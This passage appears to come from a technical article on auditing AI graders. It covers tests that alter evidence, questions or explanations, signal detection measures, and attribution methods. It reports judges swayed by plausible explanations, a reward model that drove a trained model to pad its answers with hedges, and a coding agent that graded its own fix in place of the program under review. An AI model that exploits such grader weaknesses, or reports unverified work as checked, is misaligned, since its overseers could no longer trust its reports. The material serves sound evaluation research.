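The test results made little difference. False rejections fell from 16.0% to 14.4% of correct programs, a paired difference of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.7). False acceptances of buggy programs, already below 1%, fell by half a percentage point.

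More verdicts changed than these averages suggest. On correct programs, 96 rejections became acceptances and 57 acceptances became rejections. Some of this is noise. The 96 were about 24% of all rejections of correct programs, but 17% of such rejections also became acceptances when reviewers answered the same request again.

Farrag also later found real defects in 79 of the programs labeled correct. With corrected labels, false rejections fell by only 0.4 points, and the interval included zero. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected slightly more of the programs originally labeled correct when it saw the results, although part of that rise may come from a change in how Farrag accessed the model.

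The reviewers may not have needed the test results. The programs were short, the examples were already in the task description, and reviewers caught about 99% of the bugs without the results. Passing a few examples also doesn't rule out a bug on some other input. To test whether reviewers use the results, an auditor could change one returned value so that a correct program appears to fail an example.

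Farrag's study also shows why an auditor should read the prompts that a grader receives. In the pilot, because of a wrong function name, the evidence listed every program from one benchmark as impossible to load. A later check found errors in the evidence for 389 of 1,036 programs, and Farrag repeated the affected reviews.

Letting a grader run code doesn't guarantee that it gets relevant evidence. Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so the output wasn't evidence about the original program.

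### Damaged code and a steady score

A summary score can also hide how a grader treats individual answers. Coding benchmarks often report *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a judge accepts one of a model's 32 attempts, the problem counts as solved under Pass@32, no matter how bad the other 31 are.

In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) took 32 answers to each of 421 Python problems and added an extra closing bracket to some of the answers. Python can't run a line such as `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`, so every damaged answer was wrong. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, received the problem, a reference solution and the answer.

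| Target share of answers damaged | Answers with valid syntax | Judge's Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 96.20% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 96.20% |
| 30% | 69.3% | 95.96% |
| 60% | 39.9% | 95.96% |
| 100% | 0% | 91.92% |

With up to about 60% of the answers damaged, the score fell by at most 0.24 points, or one problem out of 421. This doesn't by itself show that the judge missed the damage. When Fetanat ran the code against tests instead, Pass@32 fell by only 1.7 points, from 42.8% to 41.1%, because most problems with a working answer still had at least one that was undamaged.

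The individual verdicts are better evidence than Pass@32, which showed neither that the judge reacted to the brackets nor that it reacted far too weakly. The judge accepted 84.1% of the answers before the damage and 60.2% of the same answers after it, when it should have accepted none. Pass@1, the average acceptance rate for single answers, also fell from 84.0% to 69.2% when 60% of answers were damaged.

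The judge is an older model, and size alone may not help. On another set of answers, many with similar errors, the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B accepted about 30% of the answers with invalid syntax, while the 72B model accepted 61%.

Fetanat's test damages the response but leaves the evidence unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the judge used the reference solution. The judge may have accepted broken code because the code closely resembled the reference. To test whether the judge uses evidence, an auditor could have it grade the same damaged answers with and without Python's error message, then compare the two verdicts on each answer.

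## Reward models: removing or exchanging the question

A reward model returns a number such as –1.3, which means little by itself, whereas a prompted judge can return a verdict with a fixed meaning, such as "incorrect". Most reward models receive only a question and a response, so the question is the main thing they can check the response against. An auditor can test whether a model does this by deleting the question or swapping it for another, but a change in the raw score may not be evidence that the model uses the question.

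### The question-dependent offset

Developers train many reward models on pairs of responses to the same question, one of which people preferred. The standard method takes the difference between the model's scores for the two responses and converts it into a probability that the first is better, using the same formula as Zang and colleagues' confidence measure. It then adjusts the model to make people's choices more probable. Only the difference affects training, so the model can add the same amount to both scores without changing the result, and that amount can vary from question to question.

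Suppose a reward model scores two responses 3 and 1, and the scores become 7 and 5 when the auditor deletes the question. Both scores rose by 4, but that change may mean nothing, because the margin is still 2 and the confidence in the first response is still 88%. If the scores had instead become 2 and 2.5, neither would have moved by more than 1.5, but the preference would have reversed.

In practice, the offset isn't random. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer 4,000 questions 32 times each, then predicted the average reward for each question from its text alone. For one reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation. Some of that variation probably arises because models answer some questions better than others.

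The offset matters when someone pools responses to many questions and keeps the highest-scoring ones, but not when a reward model picks the best of several responses to one question. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same question. This left the rankings within each question unchanged but replaced 23% to 50% of the responses that six reward models selected from the pool. The new selections were less helpful by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so the differences between questions contained useful information.

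### Removing the question from math solutions

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that estimate the probability that a math solution is correct. Training on correctness labels constrains the offset of the raw scores, so changes in them are easier to interpret.

The researchers sampled 32 solutions per question and measured the absolute change in each score after they altered the input. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Deleting the last half of the steps often changed them more than deleting the first half, and deleting everything except the final answer changed them most.

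The researchers also had the reward models choose among several solutions. These are the percentages of questions for which the chosen solution was right, averaged over four math benchmarks:

| What the reward model received | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama 8B scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | Llama 8B scoring each step, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
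| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters less than the steps. That isn't true of the middle model, which lost 3.0 points without the question, 3.0 without the first half of the steps and 2.6 without the last half. The Skywork results are weak evidence either way, because selection gained only 2.1 points before anything was removed.

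The comparison is also uneven. The steps are part of the response, so deleting them makes the response worse and a good grader should give it a lower score, whereas deleting the question leaves the response unchanged.

A full solution also often restates the question. For example, anyone can work out the question from "The shop rented out 40 bicycles in April, 70 in May and 55 in June, so the total is 165". Deleting the question therefore still leaves a copy of it in the solution.

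The last row of the table is strong evidence that the two Llama models use the question. With the wrong question attached, selecting solutions with these models worked no better than not selecting. Replacing only the numbers in the question also changed Skywork's scores more than deleting the question did. A reward model could react this way by comparing the numbers in the solution with those in the question, without checking the reasoning, so the researchers may still be right that these models respond to consistency.

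Reward models differ in how much they react to a wrong question. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired math solutions with unrelated questions. Scores from Skywork's 7B model typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B hardly moved. Rewording the solution changed either model's score by less than 0.1 in most cases. Qwen's developers trained their model to find the first wrong step, and a sound solution to a different question may not contain one.

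### Attaching the wrong question

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a mismatch test on everyday requests. They calculated the *mismatch margin* as follows:

1. Score a response with its own question.
2. Score it again with each of four questions drawn at random from the other cases.
3. Subtract the average of those four scores from the score with its own question.
4. Average the result over all responses, and divide by the standard deviation of the original scores.

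For example, if a response scores 6 with its own question and 1, 0, 2 and 1 with the others, the drop is 5. If the original scores have a standard deviation of 2, the margin is 2.5.

Each drop includes the difference between the two questions' offsets. These differences roughly cancel over many random draws, because every question is equally likely to be drawn as the wrong one.

| Reward model | Mismatch margin | Own question scored highest of five | Margin with related questions | Mismatch margin without the end marker |
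|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 | 0.68 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 | 2.22 |
| DPA 7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 | 3.37 |
| URM 8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 | 0.51 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 | 0.52 |

All six models clearly detect an unrelated question, since chance in the second column would be 20%. Tulu 3's margin is low partly because margins are divided by the standard deviation of scores, and its scores vary more from question to question than the others' do. If we divide by the variation within questions instead, its margin is about 1.8 and the others are between 4.0 and 5.2, so it still reacts least.

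For the related questions, a language model wrote three new requests on a similar topic that asked for something else. Because these questions don't come from the same set as the originals, their offsets may not cancel. To check, the researchers replaced every response with the same polite, empty reply, which fits no question better than another. Skywork Llama still gave its highest score with the original question 47% of the time and DPA did so 43% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Part of their margin with related questions therefore comes from the questions themselves rather than from the mismatch between question and response.

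The expected result also becomes less clear as the wrong question gets closer to the right one. When the new question asked for only part of what the original did, the models scored the original higher in 69% to 79% of cases. A response to the full question still answers the narrower one, so failing to score the original higher isn't necessarily a fault.

Finally, the researchers replaced every question with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond," and measured how closely scores followed human ratings among answers to the same question, which cancels the offset. With the real question, the score rose by 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the rating. With the fixed instruction, the change ranged from –0.19 to 0.21 and was negative for three of the six models. These reward models could hardly rank the answers without the question. The results may differ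 from those for math because ordinary answers restate less of the question, but the two studies also used different reward models.

### A missing end marker

Chat models receive text with special markers for the start and end of each turn. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the marker at the end of the response, Skywork V2's mismatch margin fell from 3.16 to 0.51 (see table). The margin also fell sharply for the other four models that use such a marker. DPA doesn't use one, so its result stayed the same.

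A likely reason is that a reward model of this kind computes its score from its internal state at the last piece of text. If the marker was always there during training, the model has not learned to produce a meaningful score anywhere else.

An auditor who left the marker out of the input would have concluded that Skywork V2 barely checks the question. To catch such errors, the auditor can first try to reproduce the model's published benchmark score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for seven models and came within about a point in all twelve comparisons.

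A formatting error can also make a model seem to use the question more than it does. If deleting the question also deletes the user's turn and its markers, the score may change because of the unfamiliar format. Keeping the turn and replacing the question with a neutral instruction is safer.

### Scores that move when they shouldn't

A reward model is *oversensitive* if it gives different scores to equally good responses. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, illustrate this with the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. One Skywork model scored Novak Djokovic –1.3 and Robert Farah –19.3, although both won Wimbledon titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win one, scored –18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

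The researchers measured how often a better answer scored higher and how often two equally good answers scored about the same. They rescaled the scores for each question and treated a gap of up to 0.10 as a tie.

| Reward model | Better answer scored higher | Equally good answers scored about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% | 42% |
| Skywork V2 | 98% | 45% |
| GRM | 97% | 41% |
| ArmoRM | 93% | 35% |

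A reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still be oversensitive to irrelevant features such as wording. Suppose a bad answer deserves 0 and a good one deserves 1, and these features shift each score by up to 0.5 either way. Every good answer still outscores every bad one, but two good answers can differ by almost a full point. If the shifts are spread evenly over that range, only 19% of pairs of equally good answers will score within 0.1 of each other.

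The measured rates may overstate the problem, because Viswanathan and colleagues assume that all wrong answers to a question are equally bad. But even small irrelevant differences can do harm in training. In one experiment, they trained a reward model on pairs, 80% of which rewarded following instructions and 20% hedged wording. A language model trained on the reward model's scores began to fill its answers with words like "possibly", and followed instructions less well as training continued. Giving close scores the same value reduced both problems.

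Reward models seem less reliable when a response's style changes than when the question changes. Zang and colleagues found that 21 of 26 models failed to stay reliable under both kinds of change, and that the failures were more frequent and larger for style.

Because reward models can be oversensitive to wording, an auditor also needs a control that rewords the question without changing its meaning. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this, scores moved by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations. The effect of a wrong question was at least seven times as large for each model, so sensitivity to wording can't explain it.

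### Margins, ranks and standardized scores

The safest design scores two responses with two questions. Suppose both questions list the shop's rentals (40 in April, 70 in May and 55 in June), but one asks for the busiest month and the other for the quietest:

| Response | Score when the question asks for the busiest month | Score when it asks for the quietest |
|---|---|---|
| "May, with 70 rentals" | 3 | 5 |
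| "April, with 40 rentals" | 1 | 7 |

The model correctly scores the May response 2 points above the April response for the busiest month and 2 points below it for the quietest. The May response's raw scores alone would suggest that the model ignores or misreads the question, because they are higher with the wrong question than with the right one. This happens because the second question raises the scores of both responses, by 4 points on average.

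An auditor should report both the change in the margin and how often the preference reverses, because the margin can shrink to almost nothing without the preference reversing. *DynaCF* (2026) uses the same two measures for harmless rewordings of the preferred response.

When each question has many responses, the auditor can also compare how the reward model ranks them before and after removing or exchanging the question. An offset that shifts every score equally doesn't change the ranking. But an oversensitive model may order equally good responses almost arbitrarily, so it helps to count only pairs that clearly differ in quality.

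The auditor has to standardize reward models' scores before comparing them, because their scales differ. ArmoRM's scores on the Wimbledon question span little more than 0.05, while the Skywork model's scores for two correct answers differed by 18. Dividing by the standard deviation within each question keeps score offsets between questions from inflating that standard deviation.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, draw a similar distinction for models that score reasoning step by step. They add steps, reorder them or insert expressions of confidence, then distinguish a general rise in scores from a loss of sensitivity to correctness. If every score rises equally, the ranking stays the same, but more wrong solutions score above a fixed pass mark.

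### Reward models that receive images or documents

There is less evidence about reward models that receive more than a question. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that removing images from either training or testing reduced reward models' accuracy only slightly on new cases from the same dataset, but that the patterns the models had learned from text alone failed on other datasets. As with judges, a small loss of accuracy doesn't show how many preferences changed. At least one such model, VisualPRM-8B, does respond to image content, since it had the second-highest average grounding score in Khanbayov and Kurban's audit.

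Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had six reward models score summaries alongside the full news articles, but they don't report a test that exchanged the articles. An auditor could run one by scoring the summaries of two articles with each article in turn. If the articles were unrelated, a model could pass by matching topics without checking any facts. A harder test would use two summaries that differ in one fact and score both twice, first with the original article, which supports one summary, and then with an edited version that supports the other.

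## Keeping the evidence fixed and changing the explanation beside it

The tests so far change the evidence and keep the response the same. An auditor can also keep the evidence and the answer fixed and change only the explanation given with the answer. If the verdict changes, the grader is basing it at least partly on the explanation instead of the evidence.

For the bicycle chart, the grader might first see only the wrong answer, "June", and then see "June" with the reason "The June bar is the tallest on the chart, slightly above May's." The chart still shows 70 rentals in May and 55 in June, so the right verdict is "incorrect" both times. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) reports that judges of AI agents tend to agree with an agent's stated reasoning even when it is wrong.

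### The same answers with and without reasons

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, from October 2026, introduces JUPE, a benchmark for this test. It has 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often mislead models. The results below come from the main set of 180, because the other 70 tested only explanations written to persuade.

GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges then saw each image, question and answer, without an answer key. In some runs they also saw the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written while answering, and in others a short justification it wrote afterwards.

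There were also two controls. An *empty explanation* is generic text about having examined the image carefully. A *mismatched explanation* is the reasoning for a different question from the same field.

| Explanation beside the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Justification written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written while answering | 28.6% | 11.7% |
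| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

With an ordinary explanation attached, the judges rejected fewer answers of both kinds. They even accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers that they had called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation. With an empty explanation, they accepted only 10% of these answers, so random variation between runs doesn't account for most of the reversals.

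The controls also rule out a simple preference for longer responses. Empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter, which may be partly because the empty text expressed only "moderate confidence". With mismatched explanations, the judges rejected right answers more than twice as often, so the explanation's claims about the answer affected their verdicts even though the instructions asked only whether the final answer was correct.

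### Separating the ability to judge from the readiness to accept

A grader that rejects fewer wrong answers may have become worse at recognizing them, or it may have become more willing to accept answers in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two possibilities. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

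The theory assumes that a grader forms an impression of how good each answer is and accepts the answer if the impression passes a threshold. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. *Discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. The *decision criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both are in standard deviations:

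d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) – z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about –1. A criterion of 0 puts the threshold at the midpoint, and a negative one means the grader leans towards accepting.

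For the JUPE averages, the calculation is:

| | No explanation | Reasoning attached |
|---|---|---|
| z(wrong answers rejected) | z(0.424) = –0.192 | z(0.286) = –0.565 |
| z(right answers rejected) | z(0.233) = –0.729 | z(0.117) = –1.190 |
| Discriminability | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Decision criterion | –0.46 | –0.88 |

The judges accepted answers more readily but were no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If only their acceptance threshold had changed, with discriminability still at 0.54, they would have rejected about 27% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones. They actually rejected 28.6% and 11.7%.

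The researchers calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged them, so their figures differ slightly from those in the table. They report a criterion shift of –0.45, while the table gives –0.42. Their 95% interval for the change in discriminability runs from –0.10 to +0.31, which is consistent with a small loss or a moderate gain.

The formulas also assume that the impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out. If they aren't, moving the threshold alone can change d′, so an auditor shouldn't read much into a difference of 0.09.

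An explanation for a right answer can point to something in the image, while one for a wrong answer usually has to misdescribe the image. A judge that checked explanations against the image could therefore have become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but on average these judges improved little, if at all.

The judges ran with their own reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the strongest of them may do better in normal use. Asking six open-weight judges to reason first helped only a little. Reasoning attached to a wrong answer raised their ratings of it, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 13.6 points when they rated it directly and by 10.4 points when they reasoned first.

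### Why accuracy hardly moved

With the reasoning attached, accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. The average judge caught about 13 fewer of the 96 wrong answers but accepted about 10 more of the 84 right ones, a net loss of 3 or 4 correct verdicts out of 180.

The result depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. With the same rejection rates, accuracy would have risen from 70% to 76% if 80% of the answers had been right, and fallen from 49% to 41% if 80% had been wrong.

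*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares how text-only judges grade a model's answers with and without its reasoning. On a set of school math problems where 94% of the answers were right, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it led the judge to accept 99% of the answers. On factual questions where only 23% of the answers were right, seeing the reasoning cut the same judge's accuracy from 58.2% to 33.2%.

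Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges are more selective and can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors, though they note that these judges also reject more right answers. Converting their results on the factual questions into rejection rates gives a less favorable picture:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: without reasoning | With | Right answers rejected: without reasoning | With | Discriminability: without reasoning | With |
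|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% | 1.9 | 1.6 |

DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 12.8 points and Claude's by 8.2 because both became stricter, which raises accuracy when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. Neither became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

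An auditor should therefore report the two rejection rates separately. The detection rate avoids the need for a threshold by comparing the scores of a right and a wrong response, as long as both come with the same kind of explanation.

### Two judges that did not follow the pattern

Twelve of the 14 JUPE judges became more likely to accept an answer when reasoning accompanied it. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more of the wrong answers. Gemini's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 63.5%, and Luna's from 28.1% to 34.4%.

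The content of the explanations barely affected Gemini. Its criterion shifted only slightly, by +0.12 with the reasoning and by +0.11 with an empty explanation. Mismatched explanations also affected it less than they affected any other judge.

Luna's discriminability rose by 0.22 with the reasoning and by 0.50 with the later justifications. But it also rose by 0.29 with empty explanations, which contain nothing useful, so most of the gain may not come from the explanations' content. Some of it may also be chance, since each condition had only 180 answers.

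Luna did follow the general pattern on a separate set of 120 questions about everyday scenes, each with one right and one wrong answer. With justifications written by Grok 4.6, Luna rejected 70.8% of wrong answers, down from 75.0%, and 7.5% of right answers, down from 14.2%. Gemini again changed little. Across the 12 judges tested on this set, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 57.5%. The effect therefore extends beyond one set of images and one model's explanations.

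### A swayed grader may still read the image

A change in the verdict shows that the explanation influenced the grader, but not that the grader ignored the evidence. It may have given weight to both the chart and the explanation.

The JUPE blank-image test also included runs with explanations. In those runs, the 11 judges had an average discriminability of about 0.55 with the real image and 0.24 with a blank one, calculated from their average rejection rates. They were therefore using the image even when the explanation swayed them. An auditor who had run only the explanation test could have wrongly concluded that they ignored the image.

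A grader that ignores both the image and the explanation, and judges only whether the answer sounds plausible, would still pass the explanation test. The auditor has to change the evidence as well to detect such a grader.

To test whether explanations matter more when an image is hard to read, the researchers gave nine judges images that were heavily compressed or had added noise. Attaching the reasoning lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers by about 20 points with either kind of damage, compared with 17 points with clean images.

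This is a weak test, because damaging the images didn't make the judges noticeably worse. Without explanations, their discriminability was 0.53 with clean images, 0.55 with compressed ones and 0.53 with noisy ones. The result shows that the effect persists under ordinary loss of quality, but it doesn't show what happens when a judge can barely make out the image.

### Explanations that make a grader stricter

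*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift in the opposite direction. Five judges assessed restaurant recommendations against a set of criteria, using customer reviews. If a recommendation contained an error, the reviews always included the one that exposed it. The recommendation and the reviews stayed the same, while the account of how the assistant had checked its work varied from none at all to a detailed list of steps.

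The judges caught nearly every bad recommendation throughout. But they rejected 39% of the good ones when there was no account and 60% when there was a detailed one. (Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response, so a more negative criterion means a stricter judge in their paper and a more lenient one in JUPE.)

They report that discriminability held steady, at 2.42 without an account and 2.66 with a detailed one, but this result depends on very few cases. The judges missed about 4 of 285 bad recommendations without an account and none with the detailed one. When nearly every verdict is right, a few cases can change z a lot. If the judges had still missed those four with the detailed account, discriminability would have fallen to about 1.9.

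A longer account makes more claims for a judge to verify, and the judges here often couldn't verify them because the reviews didn't name the restaurant. About 60% of the stated reasons for rejecting good recommendations mentioned this problem. Adding the names reduced these rejections, but three of the five judges still rejected more good recommendations as the account got longer. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed little.

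The instructions may also matter. Chen and colleagues told the judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, while the judges in JUPE were asked only whether the answer was correct. An auditor can't assume which way an explanation will shift a grader's verdict.

### Trying to repair the judge with a prompt

The JUPE researchers tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges. These are the results with the reasoning attached, with both measures calculated from the averages:

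| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 9.8% | 0.59 | –1.00 |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 30.8% | 13.7% | 0.59 | –0.80 |
| Work out your own answer first | 26.8% | 11.2% | 0.60 | –0.92 |
| The explanation may bias you | 24.3% | 10.9% | 0.54 | –0.96 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 24.8% | 11.0% | 0.55 | –0.95 |
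| Summarize the explanation first | 22.8% | 10.5% | 0.51 | –1.00 |
| *No explanation, for comparison* | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | –0.50 |

Warnings about the explanation had almost no effect. Telling the judges to be conservative worked best, undoing about 40% of the shift in the criterion. Gemma 3 4B and 12B account for two-thirds of the extra wrong answers rejected, while InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer than before.

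None of the instructions clearly improved discriminability. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports a similar limit in a different task, where 13 models had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. Every model was more inclined to refuse when its prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering. The prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones.

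Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarizing the explanation before the judge sees it. The last row of the JUPE table shows the likely effect of removing it. The judges catch many more wrong answers, but they also reject more than twice as many right ones, and they are no better at telling the two apart.

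## Attribution: tracing a verdict to parts of the input

A swap test can show that a verdict depends on a ten-page report, but not which page mattered. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the verdict. The parts can be passages, single words or regions of an image, and can come from the evidence, the response or the instructions.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the parts of the input that cause an output from the parts that support it. If a grader misreads a sentence and wrongly rejects a response, that sentence caused the verdict without supporting it. An auditor checking what the grader used is looking for the parts that caused the verdict.

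### Leaving out one passage at a time

The simplest method, *leave-one-out*, deletes each passage in turn and grades the response again. A passage's value is the verdict with everything present minus the verdict without that passage. A document with 20 passages takes 21 runs.

Suppose a grader checks two claims against a bicycle shop's annual report, returning 1 for "supported" and 0 for "not enough information". Each claim has its own two relevant passages. The first claim is that the shop rented out 70 bicycles in May. Both passages state this, so either is enough. The second claim is that the shop rented out more bicycles in May than in June. One passage gives the May figure and the other gives the June figure, so the grader needs both.

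| Passages the grader sees | Verdict when either is enough | Verdict when both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If either of two passages is enough to produce the verdict, leave-one-out gives each a value of 1 – 1 = 0, but if both are needed, each gets 1 – 0 = 1.

An auditor who saw only the zeros might conclude that the grader ignores the report, because a grader that accepted the claim from stored knowledge would produce the same zeros. If the auditor saw only the ones, they might conclude that each passage establishes the claim on its own, but neither does.

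Noise is also a problem in long documents. If 2% of verdicts change when the grader runs again on the same input, about two sentences in a 100-sentence report will appear by chance to affect the verdict.

### Shapley values

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the passages one at a time in a random order and recording how much each one changes the verdict when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For *n* passages,

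value of passage i = Σ [ |S|! (n – |S| – 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) – v(S) ]

Here v is the verdict, and the sum runs over every set S of the other passages, including the empty set.

When either passage alone is enough, the one added first changes the verdict from 0 to 1, and the other has no effect. Each passage is added first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. When both passages are needed, the one added second changes the verdict, so each again gets half the credit.

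The passages' Shapley values add up to the verdict with all the passages minus the verdict with none. If the grader relied on stored knowledge, both passages would get 0, so this method can distinguish repeated evidence from unused evidence. But in both of our cases, it gives each passage half the credit. An auditor might conclude that deleting one passage would remove half of the support, when it would remove none in the first case and all of it in the second. With only two passages, it's better to report all four verdicts (with both passages, with each one alone, and with neither).

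The main drawback is that an exact calculation needs a verdict for every combination of parts. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives a toy example in which a reward model scores the text "I like apples". Three words make eight combinations, while 20 passages make more than a million. Auditors can estimate the values from a sample of orders, or divide the input into fewer, larger parts. *SCAR* (2025) groups words into phrases for this reason. *TokenShapley* (2025) calculates values for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds them up to value a sentence.

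For a reward model, the auditor should divide up the margin between two responses, because a raw score also includes the question-dependent offset.

### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

ContextCite needs far fewer runs. It works as follows:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model and record how probable its original output is now.
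3. Repeat this at least 32 times.
4. Convert the probabilities to log odds, and fit a linear model that predicts them from which sentences were present.

Each sentence's weight in the linear model is its attribution. The fitting method, lasso, sets small weights to zero because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have taken 99.

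In tests on answers and summaries by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs identified influential sentences as well as or better than leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients. An auditor can apply it to a grader by treating the verdict as the output. If the grader doesn't provide probabilities, the auditor has to use its scores or repeat each run several times.

In one ContextCite experiment, Llama-3-8B graded its own answers. It was better at judging whether they were correct when it saw only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest than when it saw the whole text.

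In the two-passage example, a linear model fitted directly to the verdicts gives each passage a weight of one half in both cases, if every combination appears equally often. But the model fits badly. When either passage is enough, it predicts a verdict of 0.25 with neither passage, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. An auditor who looked only at the weights might conclude that the passages contribute independently. To avoid this mistake, the auditor can compare the model's predictions with the results of new deletions, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did.

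The method can also miss a fact that the input repeats. If a report states the same fact in five sentences, only one random deletion in 32 removes all five, and a sample of 32 runs has a 36% chance of never removing the fact completely. The linear model may then set all five weights to zero, and the auditor may conclude that the grader didn't use the fact.

### Why deletion can mislead

Deleting part of an input makes the input unusual, and a grader may react to the gap instead of the missing information, as it can with a blank image. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a fixed color, which reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information had therefore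 survived, and the unfamiliar format caused most of the original drop.

The *remove-and-retrain* test evaluates an attribution method by deleting the pixels that the method ranks highest, training a new model, and measuring how far accuracy falls. Several popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

Retraining shows which pixels are useful for the task, but the new model may not use the same ones as the original. Accuracy may also stay high until every copy of a repeated feature is removed. Auditors can rarely retrain a commercial grader anyway.

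A quicker check is to compare the effect of deleting the highest-ranked part with that of deleting a random part of similar size. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) did this for two simple scorers that compare a text with stored examples. Deleting the highest-ranked example moved a keyword scorer's score ten times as far as deleting a random one, and an embedding scorer's 2.3 times as far, so the rankings had identified the more influential examples. But deleting the highest-ranked example changed only 4% of the keyword scorer's verdicts and none of the embedding scorer's.

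### Gradients and integrated gradients

A *gradient* measures how quickly the output changes when one part of the input changes very slightly. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives the gradients for every part of the input, but the auditor needs access to the model's weights to do this.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a grader is 50% confident, a small increase in its log odds raises its confidence by about 0.25 times that increase. If it's 99.3% confident, the multiplier is only 0.007. The gradient can therefore be almost zero for a passage that made the grader confident. Taking the gradient of the log odds avoids this problem, but other parts of the model can also become almost unresponsive to small changes.

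In the two-passage example, let a and b be the strengths of the passages, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). We can write the verdict as a + b – ab when either passage is enough, and as ab when both are needed. With both passages fully present, both gradients are 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so they would mislead an auditor in the same way as leave-one-out.

*Integrated gradients* average the gradient over a series of steps from an uninformative reference input to the real one:

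attribution = (real value – reference value) × average gradient along the way

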